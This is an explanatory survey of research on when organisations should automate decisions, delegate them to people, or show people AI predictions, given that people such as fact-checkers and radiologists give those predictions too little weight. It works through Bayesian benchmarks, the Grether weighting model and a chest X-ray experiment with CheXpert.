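# Automating, delegating and disclosing AI predictions when people under-respond to them

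## Three ways to use an AI prediction

Many organisations have to answer the same yes/no question thousands of times. A fact-checking service has to decide whether a claim is true, a hospital whether a chest X-ray shows a disease, and a child-protection office whether a report of maltreatment needs investigating. Machine-learning systems now predict the answers, in some tasks more accurately than most of the people who do the work. An organisation with such a system can decide a case using the prediction alone, give the case to a person without the prediction, or give the person both. Computer scientists have studied this choice as "algorithmic triage", and economists as part of the design of human-AI collaboration. The choice would be fairly easy if people made the best possible use of the predictions they saw. Experiments have found that people often give AI predictions too little weight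 relative to their own judgement, and this changes which cases an organisation should automate and what it should tell the people who decide the rest.

### Predictions and own signals

For each case, the AI gives a prediction, written x, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that the correct answer is "yes". A prediction is confident if it is close to 0 or 1 and uncertain if it is near 0.5. Predictions are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the cases given 0.7 turn out to be "yes". Raw scores from a machine-learning model are often uncalibrated, but an organisation can calibrate them if it has both scores and correct answers for a sample of past cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), a study of fact-checking. They sorted the model's raw scores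 on statements drawn from Wikipedia into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin.

Calibration is a weak requirement. In their database, 65.4% of the statements are true, so an AI that assigned every statement a probability of 0.654 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell true statements from false ones. A more informative AI makes predictions closer to 0 and 1 that still match how often the statements are true.

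People usually have some information that the AI lacks. A person's own signal is whatever they know or find out about a case apart from the AI prediction. In the fact-checking experiment, participants could search the web but GPT-4o could not. The gap can be wider in medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists predictions from an algorithm that uses only the X-ray image. A cloudy patch on such an image may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but cancer becomes more probable if the patient's notes mention no persistent cough. The radiologists' diagnoses improved when the researchers gave them the patients' notes.

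### Automation, delegation and disclosure

Under automation, the organisation decides a case using the AI prediction alone. Under delegation, it gives the case to a person to decide. Disclosure means showing that person the AI prediction before they decide, either in full ("0.83") or in part ("likely true"). The usual way to treat cases differently is selective automation, in which the organisation uses the AI prediction to choose which cases to automate and delegates the rest.

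Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, combines automation with disclosure when it screens reports of child maltreatment. An algorithm assigns each report a risk score. If the score is above certain thresholds, the county takes the case forward automatically. Otherwise, a social worker sees the score along with the other available information and makes the decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses the county as a leading example.

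If an AI is calibrated, the accuracy of automating a case depends only on the AI's prediction. Among cases given a 0.8 probability of "yes", 80% are "yes", so answering "yes" is right 80% of the time. Among cases given 0.1, answering "no" is right 90% of the time. In general, for a prediction of x, "yes" is right with probability x and "no" with probability 1−x, so choosing the likelier answer gives an accuracy of max(x, 1−x). Plotted against x, this is a V that falls from 1 at both ends to 0.5 at x = 0.5. Averaging it over all cases gives the accuracy of automating everything. For GPT-4o on the fact-checking statements, that average was 73.3%, about eight percentage points better than calling every statement true.

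The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a hospital considers a missed disease worse than a false alarm, the cut-off between "yes" and "no" falls below 0.5. For example, if a false alarm does a quarter of the harm of a missed disease, the hospital should answer "yes" whenever x is above 0.2. The radiology study allows the two mistakes to differ in harm, while the fact-checking study only counts correct answers.

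### The Bayesian benchmark

The Bayesian benchmark is the decision of a person who has both the same AI prediction and her own signal, and who weighs all the available information correctly by the laws of probability. On average, she cannot do worse than the AI prediction alone. She could always ignore her own signal and repeat the AI's more likely answer, which would give her an accuracy of max(x, 1−x), and she departs from that answer only when doing so raises her chance of being right.

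The same point has a short proof. Let p be the probability of "yes" that she arrives at after combining x with her own signal. She picks the likelier answer, so she is right with probability max(p, 1−p). Her own signal pushes p above x in some cases and below it in others, but across all the cases with prediction x, the average of p must come back to x, because a fraction x of those cases really are "yes". Since max(p, 1−p) is V-shaped, its average over a spread of values is at least as large as its value at the middle of the spread:

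average of max(p, 1−p) ≥ max(x, 1−x).

The two sides are equal when no signal she might receive would move p across 0.5, so the information she has and the AI lacks never changes her answer.

This is an instance of a general result about evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a neglected forerunner of the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ramsey had also proved that free information is beneficial in expectation, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published decades after he wrote it.

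The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a good prediction can still mislead in a particular case. It also requires the prediction to be "free", and a prediction isn't free in this sense if it changes what else the person finds out. Someone who sees a confident prediction may investigate less because she already has an answer, an effect known as effort crowd-out. If she reasons correctly, she will still be at least as accurate on average as the AI alone, however little she investigates, because she can always copy its prediction. But she may be less accurate than she would have been without the AI, if the investigation she skipped would have improved her accuracy more than the prediction did.

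The guarantee also assumes that the person wants what the organisation wants. Xu considers a social worker who investigates too few reports because he finds investigating burdensome. In that model, the organisation strictly gains from handing over the decision if and only if it would make the same choice as the social worker once it had seen his information. If his goals are too far from the organisation's, his extra knowledge does not make up for the difference, even though he reasons perfectly.

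If people share the organisation's goals and reason correctly, the only reason to automate is to save the cost of their time. In the radiology study, the organisation chooses the option for each AI prediction that minimises the expected harm from wrong decisions, converted into dollars, plus the cost of the radiologist's time. If radiologists reasoned correctly, the organisation would automate the confident predictions, where a second look is not worth the wage, and send every other case to a radiologist who sees the prediction. The fact-checking study leaves wages out of its calculation, so in that study an organisation whose people reasoned correctly would have no reason to automate anything.

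### What under-response changes

People under-respond when they move less towards the AI prediction than the Bayesian benchmark does, whatever the cause. The guarantee then no longer holds, as a small example shows.

Suppose a calibrated AI gives each of 100 claims a 0.9 probability of being true, and 90 of them are true. A fact-checker looks into each claim, and her own evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false and regardless of the AI's prediction. Automation answers "true" every time and gets 90 claims right. A fact-checker who correctly combined the AI's prediction with her own evidence would do the same. She would start from the AI's odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "true", and evidence against the claim, which counts 4 to 1 for "false", would still leave odds of 9 to 4 in favour of "true". A fact-checker who goes only by her own evidence recognises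 72 of the 90 true claims and 8 of the 10 false ones, so she gets 80 right. She overrules the AI on 26 claims and is right on only 8 of them.

She can end up there even if she gives the AI some weight. If she treats its odds of 9 to 1 as 3 to 1, contrary evidence worth 4 to 1 will outweigh the AI's prediction. She makes the same mistakes if she overrates her own evidence, treating 4 to 1 as 10 to 1.

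If the AI gives 0.5 to another 100 claims, automation gets 50 of these right and the fact-checker 80. Over all 200 claims, full automation scores 140, and the fact-checker who sees every prediction but goes by her own evidence scores 160. Selective automation, which automates the first hundred and delegates the second, scores 170. A fact-checker who reasoned correctly would also score 170, but this tie depends on the simple form of the evidence. If some of her evidence were much stronger than the rest, she could overrule the AI on just those claims and beat selective automation.

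The participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment behaved like the fact-checker in the example. When they saw the AI's prediction, they were less accurate than the prediction alone if x was below about 0.33 or above about 0.69. At x = 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for automation. Accuracy below max(x, 1−x) is enough to establish under-response, even without knowing what evidence each participant had. A participant who always followed the AI would have an accuracy of exactly max(x, 1−x), so anyone less accurate must be overruling the AI wrongly more often than rightly. However, a participant can be more accurate than this and still give the AI too little weight.

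Under-response is therefore a reason to automate, in addition to saving wages. When people make mistakes in combining a prediction with their own information, it can also be better not to show them the prediction. Withholding it would have no benefit if they combined the two correctly and put in the same effort either way. In the radiology study, the best policy assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the prediction.

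### Origins in algorithmic triage

The question grew out of an older one in computer science about when a classifier should decline to answer. Work on this "reject option" goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's error rate and the share of cases it rejects. In the standard version, each rejected case carries a fixed penalty c, and the classifier should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 1−c. The calculation doesn't include what happens to the rejected cases.

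In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took into account the decision-maker who receives the cases a model passes on, and called the new problem "learning to defer". Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a non-pigmented form of it. Under the older approach, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at that form, the system as a whole does better when the model answers despite its uncertainty. The older approach is the special case in which the doctor is equally reliable on every patient. Madras and colleagues let the doctor have information the model lacks, but they treated the doctor's way of deciding as a "fixed, unknown black-box".

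*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argued that asking which cases to automate was more useful than asking whether algorithms could outperform doctors on average. An organisation chooses a set of cases for the algorithm and spreads a fixed amount of human effort over the others to minimise total errors. The paper tested this on photographs of the retina used to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

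The gain came from the uneven spread of the algorithm's errors and from freeing up doctors' time. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, while doctors were less likely to err than it was on about 5%. Automating the easy images let several doctors grade each of the remaining ones.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the rule for a single case: defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. For yes/no questions with calibrated predictions, that means comparing the expert's accuracy with max(x, 1−x). They also showed that training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help, because a model of limited capacity does better to specialise in the cases the expert handles badly than to aim for good average performance. Later papers, many of which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*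 (2025) lists, extended the method to several experts and to numerical predictions.

All of this work treats a person's accuracy on a case as fixed once it has been estimated from past decisions. Raghu and colleagues did, however, let human error fall as the organisation assigned more effort to a case. They also noted that doctors who saw the algorithm's output might use it, but they thought this would be hard to model in advance. Their main results make no assumption about it.

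Economists have taken people's responses into account in choosing how to use an AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives either an employee or an AI authority over a decision. When the organisation needs the employee to put effort into learning about the decision, it is more likely to leave the decision with the employee, and it invests less in making the AI reliable.

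Automation can change people's beliefs as well as their effort, even when the organisation discloses no AI predictions. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that automates only the answer "true", when the AI's probability that a statement is true is above 0.58, and sends the remaining statements to people without the AI prediction. A triage calculation would estimate people's accuracy on those statements at 61.2%, which is how accurate unaided participants were on them. But those participants were judging a mixture in which 65.4% of statements were true. People who know that the AI has removed the likely truths will expect more falsehoods among the rest and judge accordingly. Allowing for this raises the predicted accuracy to 65.3%. The experiment did not include this policy, so the higher figure is a forecast, based on the accuracy curve V(x), the probability that a person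 decides correctly when told that the AI's probability is x.

Computer scientists have since begun to treat disclosure as a decision in its own right. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate for each case how often people err with and without a piece of supporting information, such as an AI prediction. Their rule is to disclose the information where they estimate that it reduces errors or, if the organisation can make only a limited number of disclosures, where it reduces them most. Estimating both error rates requires decisions made with and without the information, so different people judge the same case in each condition. In two user studies, this rule did better than, or about as well as, letting participants choose when to see the information, depending on the task. The researchers suspect that people follow advice less closely when they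 haven't asked for it.

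## How people combine an AI prediction with their own judgement

A fact-checker who wrongly overrules a confident AI may have treated its odds of 9 to 1 as 3 to 1, or treated her own evidence of 4 to 1 against the AI's prediction as 10 to 1. Economists describe both mistakes with a model that puts one weight on the AI's evidence and another on the person's own. The same model can represent a third mistake, which is to count information twice when the person and the AI both have it. This third mistake matters most for deciding whether to show people a prediction at all.

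### Log-odds

The model works with log-odds instead of probabilities. If the probability of "yes" is p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has 1.39, 0.9 has 2.20 and 0.99 has 4.60. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 have log-odds of −1.39, −2.20 and −4.60. The scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.41.

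Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up. Under Bayes' rule, a person who receives new evidence multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the Bayesian benchmark's log-odds are the log-odds from the person's own signal plus the logarithm of the AI prediction's likelihood ratio ("the evidence from the AI" for short).

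If the AI prediction and the person's own signal are independent given the true answer, the evidence from the AI is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the base rate, the overall share of "yes" cases. Both the prediction and the person's own estimate already include the base rate, so combining them without the subtraction would count it twice. The subtraction changes nothing when the base rate is one half, but it can matter a lot otherwise. For the two main findings in the radiology study, an expert panel judged about 15% of cases positive. An AI prediction of 0.3 is then evidence for disease, even though it is well below one half, because it multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

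### The Grether model

The economist David Grether introduced the model in 1980. For a person who sees an AI prediction, it is:

reported log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from own signal).

A Bayesian would set both weights, b and d, to 1, provided the evidence term is correct. People with a weight below 1 treat information as weaker than it is, and people with a weight above 1 treat it as stronger. For example, someone who treats odds of 9 to 1 as 3 to 1 has b = 0.5, because 3 is the square root of 9. Someone who treats odds of 4 to 1 as 10 to 1 has a d of about 1.66.

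Psychologists studied such weights long before anyone applied them to AI predictions. In one experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two-thirds of the cards in one deck had a certain mark, as did one-third of those in another. Someone picked a deck at random and drew 12 cards, 8 of which had the mark. The probability that these came from the first deck is 94%, but the median participant answered 70%. In log-odds, that is 0.85 instead of 2.77, which means the participant gave the evidence a weight of about 0.31.

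Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, pooled 16 papers with problems of this kind and found that people mostly draw too little from evidence. The average weight was 0.20 across all the problems with even prior odds, and 0.38 in the experiments that paid participants for accuracy. It was closer to 1 when participants saw a single card or chip (0.70, or 0.86 with payment). The weights vary with the task, and Benjamin uses them only to describe how far people depart from Bayes' rule, not as fixed traits. Agarwal and colleagues take a similar view in the radiology paper. A radiologist who reasons badly about an AI whose accuracy she knows may have the same weight as one who reasons well about an AI whose accuracy she underestimates.

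### A worked example

Suppose that half of all cases are "yes" and that the AI prediction and the person's own signal are independent given the answer. The probability of "yes" is 0.2 based on her signal alone and 0.9 based on the AI prediction alone. The table compares the benchmark with two pairs of estimated weights, the first for professional radiologists and the second for lay fact-checkers.

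| Weights | From the AI | From own signal | Total log-odds | Probability of "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, d = 1 (benchmark) | +2.20 | −1.39 | +0.81 | 0.69 | yes |
| b = 0.26, d = 0.88 | +0.57 | −1.22 | −0.65 | 0.34 | no |
| b = 0.8, d = 1.6 | +1.76 | −2.22 | −0.46 | 0.39 | no |

About 69 of 100 cases with these two signals are "yes". The benchmark gets those 69 right, while a person with either of the other pairs of weights gets only 31 right.

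The two people make the same mistake for different reasons, which we can see by correcting one weight at a time. If the person with the radiologists' weights gave the AI its full weight of 1, she would arrive at 0.73 and answer "yes". Correcting only the weight on her own signal would leave her at 0.31. The person with the fact-checkers' weights would arrive at 0.59 and answer "yes" if she corrected only the weight on her own signal. If she corrected only the weight on the AI, she would end up just under 0.5 and still answer "no".

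The weights also determine how confident the AI must be before it changes her mind. If her own signal is 0.2, the benchmark answer becomes "yes" once the AI prediction is above 0.8. She switches at about 0.94 with the fact-checkers' weights and at about 0.99 with the radiologists' weights. She makes mistakes when the prediction falls between 0.8 and the point where she switches. Under-response does little harm when the AI is uncertain, because a prediction of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum and the weights then have no effect on her answer.

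### Three errors

AI neglect means giving the AI's evidence too little weight (b below 1). Overconfidence means giving one's own signal more weight than its accuracy justifies (d above 1). Economists and psychologists also use "overconfidence" for an inflated view of one's own abilities or prospects, and Benjamin recommends separate names. Here it means "overprecision", or being too certain.

The two central papers define neglect differently. In the radiology paper, "automation neglect" means that b is less than d, so only the relative weights count. The fact-checking paper assesses each weight separately by holding one signal fixed, varying the other, and comparing the change in the person's log-odds with the change in the benchmark's. The fact-checkers' weights of 0.8 on the AI prediction and 1.6 on their own judgement are a clear case of neglect by the first definition, but show mild AI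 neglect and strong overconfidence by the second.

Signal dependence neglect is an error in the evidence term, not in the weights, so it can occur even if b and d are both exactly 1. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray will base their estimates partly on the same features, so the radiologist should count as evidence only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. A radiologist who neglects this dependence counts the whole prediction, as if the AI had examined the patient independently.

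AI neglect and overconfidence can produce the same answers. If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally harmful, a person answers "yes" whenever her log-odds are above 0. Doubling both weights, b and d, doubles her log-odds but doesn't change their sign, so her answers depend only on the ratio of b to d. Someone with pure AI neglect (b = 0.5, d = 1) and someone with pure overconfidence (b = 1, d = 2) therefore give the same answer in every case and have the same accuracy curve V(x). The fact-checkers' weights also have a ratio of one half.

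As Agarwal and colleagues point out in their fact-checking study, researchers therefore can't tell from the accuracy curve whether people underrate the AI or overrate themselves. To tell the two apart, they need the probabilities people report. In the worked example, the person with pure AI neglect would report 0.43 and the one with pure overconfidence 0.36. Overconfident people give more extreme probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Researchers also need to know how informative each person's own signal was, which usually requires observing their judgements without the AI.

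### Where the model fits badly

The Grether model assumes that people add up evidence in log-odds, but this isn't always a good description. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied AI advice that came without a probability. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Their 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw a message from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates.

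When the AI said "Over 21", participants who had been nearly sure that the person was under 21 raised their probability of "over 21" from 0.025 to 0.318 on average. Those who had started between 0.4 and 0.5 raised theirs by only about 0.08. Given how often the AI was right, its message should have multiplied the odds by about 2.8. Taking participants' first estimates at face value, that would move 0.025 to only 0.07, but 0.45 to 0.69, so the first group responded too much and the second too little. Participants who were already at least 90% sure of "over 21" hardly moved when the AI agreed. If the large jump came from people giving little weight to their own views, these participants should have moved back towards the middle.

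Two other rules fitted the averages better. Under the first, a person moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a belief that is typical for the message. Under the second, she moves part of the way towards the closest belief that is consistent with the message, or stays put if she already agrees. Half of the participants were told how accurate the AI was, which made little difference to how they updated. These findings are a reason not to apply the Grether model to bare recommendations, but they are weaker evidence about stated probabilities, which the radiologists received. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to the radiologists' decisions and found that the Grether form approximated it well.

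### When seeing a prediction can hurt

Under-response alone does not make a prediction harmful. In the radiology paper, Agarwal and colleagues prove two propositions about when showing a prediction can lead to a worse decision than withholding it. They count a decision as worse if it is worse in expectation, given everything the person and the AI know. The comparison assumes that the person would interpret her own signal correctly without the AI, and that she looks into the case equally carefully with or without the prediction.

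The first proposition, which covers the two weights, shows that someone with AI neglect alone (b below 1, d = 1, and no double-counting) never does worse with the prediction than without it, whatever the signals and however harmful each kind of mistake. This is because she starts from the same place as the benchmark and moves in the same direction, but less far. If her smaller move is enough to change her answer, the benchmark's larger move would change it too, so whenever the prediction changes her answer, the change is justified. She does worse than the benchmark only because she doesn't change her answer often enough.

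Someone who gives the AI too much weight has no such protection. Suppose b = 2 and d = 1, and her own signal is again 0.2. If the AI prediction is 0.7, the benchmark probability is 0.37, so the benchmark answer stays "no". Her probability is 0.58, so she switches to "yes". The two answers differ for every prediction between about 0.67 and 0.8. Both are "no" below that range and "yes" above it.

A diagram can show the difference, with the log-odds from the person's own signal on the horizontal axis and the evidence from the AI on the vertical axis. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the boundary between "no" and "yes" without the AI is a vertical line through zero, with "yes" on the right. The benchmark boundary is a diagonal from the upper left to the lower right, with "yes" above it. The AI should change the person's answer in the two wedges between these lines. Under AI neglect, the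 boundary is steeper than the diagonal and lies inside the wedges, so the person corrects some of these cases and misses the rest. If she gives the AI too much weight, her boundary is flatter than the diagonal, and she changes answers she should have kept in the cases between the two.

Under the first proposition, a prediction can also do harm if d differs from 1 and the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Suppose a false alarm does half the harm of a missed disease, so that a radiologist should order a follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above one third. Based on her own signal, the probability is 0.3, so she would not order one. She then sees an AI prediction that carries no evidence, but she gives both it and her own signal half their proper weight. This moves her estimate towards even odds, to 0.40, and she orders an unnecessary follow-up. She weights the two correctly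 relative to each other, so by the radiology paper's definition she shows neither neglect nor its opposite. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is at log-odds of 0, and scaling the total up or down cannot move it past the cut-off. In that case, a prediction cannot do harm to anyone who gives the AI less weight than her own signal, even if she is overconfident.

The second proposition is about signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI prediction and one's own information as independent when they overlap. Seeing the prediction then makes a person's decision worse for some possible signals, whatever positive weights she uses and however harmful each mistake is. Because she counts the shared information twice, she can adjust her judgement too far or in the wrong direction.

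Suppose half of the patients at a clinic have a disease. One patient's X-ray shows a shadow, which is evidence of 4 to 1 for the disease. The radiologist and the AI both take it into account. The AI also detects a fine texture in the shadow that the radiologist can't see, which is evidence of 2 to 1 against the disease. Its odds are therefore 2 to 1 for the disease, a prediction of 0.67. The radiologist has also read the patient's notes, which the AI doesn't have, and these are evidence of 5 to 1 against. Her odds are therefore 4 to 5, a probability of 0.44, so she answers "no".

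The AI's prediction should make her more confident in that answer. She already knows about the shadow, so the only new information in the prediction is the texture, which is evidence against the disease. Combining all three pieces of evidence gives odds of 2 to 5 for the disease, or a probability of 0.29. But if she treats the AI's 0.67 as entirely new evidence, favouring the disease by 2 to 1, she will arrive at odds of 8 to 5, or a probability of 0.62, and change a well-founded "no" to a "yes".

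If she also had AI neglect, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence, she would still move in the wrong direction but reach only 0.49, so she would keep her answer. One error can therefore limit the harm from another, and training radiologists to trust the AI more could make their decisions worse if they kept double-counting.

### What each error implies for policy

If AI neglect is the only problem, an organisation should automate the cases where people would do worse than the AI, and can safely show the prediction in the rest. In the earlier 200-claim example, where the fact-checker's own evidence was always worth 4 to 1, selective automation fully made up for her under-response.

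When both mistakes are equally harmful, overconfidence leads to the same policy as AI neglect because it leads to the same answers. But the two have to be corrected differently. Persuading people that the AI is accurate addresses AI neglect but does little for someone who trusts her own research too much, as the person with the fact-checkers' weights illustrates. If the mistakes are not equally harmful, the organisation also has to check whether showing the prediction does harm in some cases.

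Moderately confident predictions are risky to show to people who give the AI too much weight, because these people may change answers they should have kept. Very confident predictions are safer, because following them usually matches the benchmark.

Signal dependence neglect is the strongest reason to have people judge cases without seeing the prediction. Suppose that 120 of the clinic's 180 patients with the same shadow and texture have the disease, and that the notes point to the right answer in five cases out of six, always with evidence of 5 to 1. A radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction follows the notes and gets 150 patients right. If she sees the prediction and double-counts the shadow, she answers "yes" for everyone and gets 120 right, as many as automation would. Withholding the prediction is therefore the best policy for these patients, even though the AI has information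 that she lacks. Automation could be better for patients whose notes were less informative. The choice depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's and how much each has that the other lacks. Some theoretical models derive the best policy from assumptions about that overlap.

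## Radiologists with AI predictions

An organisation usually needs data to learn how much its AI's information overlaps with its staff's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this overlap for chest X-rays in an experiment that varied what professional radiologists could see. They used the results to work out which cases a hospital should leave to the AI, which it should give to a radiologist, and when that radiologist should see the AI's prediction.

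### The experiment

The 227 participants were practising radiologists. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read X-rays remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. The cases came from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospital. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each possible finding on a list.

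Radiologists always saw the patient's X-ray. The experiment independently varied whether they also saw CheXpert's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). In each of the four conditions, they used a slider to report the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results are about two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the space between the lungs).

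Before starting, participants read about CheXpert's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

Radiologists differ widely in skill, so comparing a group with the AI to a group without it would have required a very large sample, and radiologists are expensive. Each participant therefore worked both with and without the AI. But a radiologist who sees a patient twice may recall the first reading or the AI's earlier prediction. The researchers used three designs, each with a different weakness.

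| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition, in random order | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without the AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember earlier sessions |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it | The effect of the AI is mixed with that of a second look |

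The two-week gap in Design 2 seems to have worked. Radiologists' reports moved towards AI predictions shown in the current session, but predictions from an earlier session had no detectable effect. The main results were also similar across the three designs.

The researchers judged accuracy against a "diagnostic standard" set by five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists assessed all 324 patients using both the X-ray and the clinical history, and a finding counts as present if the average of their five probabilities is above 0.5. This standard is expert opinion and may sometimes be wrong about the patient, but many chest conditions have no definitive test. Where tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients whom a radiologist has already flagged, so the patients with confirmed diagnoses are not representative. The US Food and Drug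 Administration often accepts similar standards when it evaluates medical AI.

### Average effects

The researchers compared the AI with the participants by AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on how someone ranks the cases, it doesn't penalise a radiologist whose probabilities are all too high or all too low.

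CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the participants. Statistically combining its prediction with a radiologist's unaided report raised the AUC to 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the participants. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI lacked.

The participants did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but their average distance from the diagnostic standard stayed about the same. That distance was 0.226 with neither the AI nor the clinical history. The AI increased it by an estimated 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, and clinical history reduced it by 4.0%.

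Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which reuses the data, points out that the recorded time includes reading the AI's output and entering answers as well as making the diagnosis.

The claim that the AI outperforms most radiologists depends on whose opinion counts as correct. The researchers also built a standard from the assessments of the other participants who had seen the clinical history. It agreed with the Mount Sinai standard in 88.9% of cases, but the AI beat only 43% of participants when measured against it, compared with 78% under the Mount Sinai standard. The second standard may favour participants because they may share habits that the Mount Sinai specialists don't have. The finding that showing radiologists the AI's predictions has no worthwhile average benefit is more robust. Across six alternative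 versions of the analysis, the effect on radiologists without clinical history ranged from a 3% improvement to a 9% deterioration.

CheXpert is also an old model, and studies of other systems have been more favourable. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a systematic review of work on chest X-rays and CT scans, found that physicians generally did better with AI. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, twelve physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, four weeks apart, and a commercial AI raised their average AUC from 0.861 to 0.886. The 111 radiologists in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* also scored higher and read faster with AI, but they all read the 50 images with AI after the 50 without it, so practice could account for some of the difference.

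The zero average therefore doesn't hold for all chest X-ray AI, but CheXpert's age doesn't explain it. By the Mount Sinai standard, the AI ranked cases better than most participants did, so most would have improved their ranking by copying it.

### Where the prediction helped and where it hurt

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 0.2, radiologists who saw the prediction came closer to the diagnostic standard. When the prediction was uncertain, between about 0.2 and 0.6, those who saw it did worse than those who didn't, both in the probabilities they reported and in their follow-up decisions. Predictions between 0.6 and 0.8 appeared to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and very few patients had predictions above 0.8.

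The harm in the middle is the more informative result, because it could not have happened if the radiologists had combined the two sources correctly or ignored the AI. They must have responded to the prediction in a way that made their judgement less accurate.

The researchers also sorted cases by the radiologist's own unaided report. In this analysis, the AI helped when radiologists were unsure and hurt when they were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because chance could produce a similar pattern. Some of the reports near zero are low by accident, and second reports on those patients would tend to be higher even without an AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, warn about this regression to the mean in the same data. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids the problem because the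 prediction for a patient doesn't change.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the readings by how wrong the AI was. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts' average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 readings. Radiologists evidently had trouble recognising the AI's mistakes. A hospital can't use this result directly to decide when to show a prediction, because at that point it knows the prediction but not the AI's error.

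### Estimating the weights

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the Grether model, in which b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own signal. In a laboratory experiment with cards or chips, the researcher knows how strong each piece of evidence is. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't observe what a radiologist had noticed in an X-ray, so they had to infer it from the reports.

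They used the 68 radiologists in Designs 2 and 3, who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They treated the probability a radiologist reported without the AI as her own signal, and used the model to explain the probability she reported with the AI.

The remaining term is the evidence from the AI. If a radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, this term depends only on the prediction and the base rate. If she accounts for the information they share, calculating the term also requires the true probability of a finding given both the AI's prediction and her own report. The researchers estimated that probability with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and predicted each patient's result using a model trained on other patients. The calculation assumes that the radiologist's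 reported probabilities capture all the information that her reading shares with the AI's prediction.

Radiologists are also inconsistent, and the same radiologist may give the same X-ray 0.2 on one reading and 0.3 on the next. This noise would distort the weights and, in particular, make d look too small. The researchers therefore used the other radiologists' reports on the same patient to isolate the part of each report that reflects the case rather than the reader's momentary judgement.

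They compared three models of what radiologists do.

| Model | b | d | Misfit (J-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as independent of her own reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for the overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for the overlap, using all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

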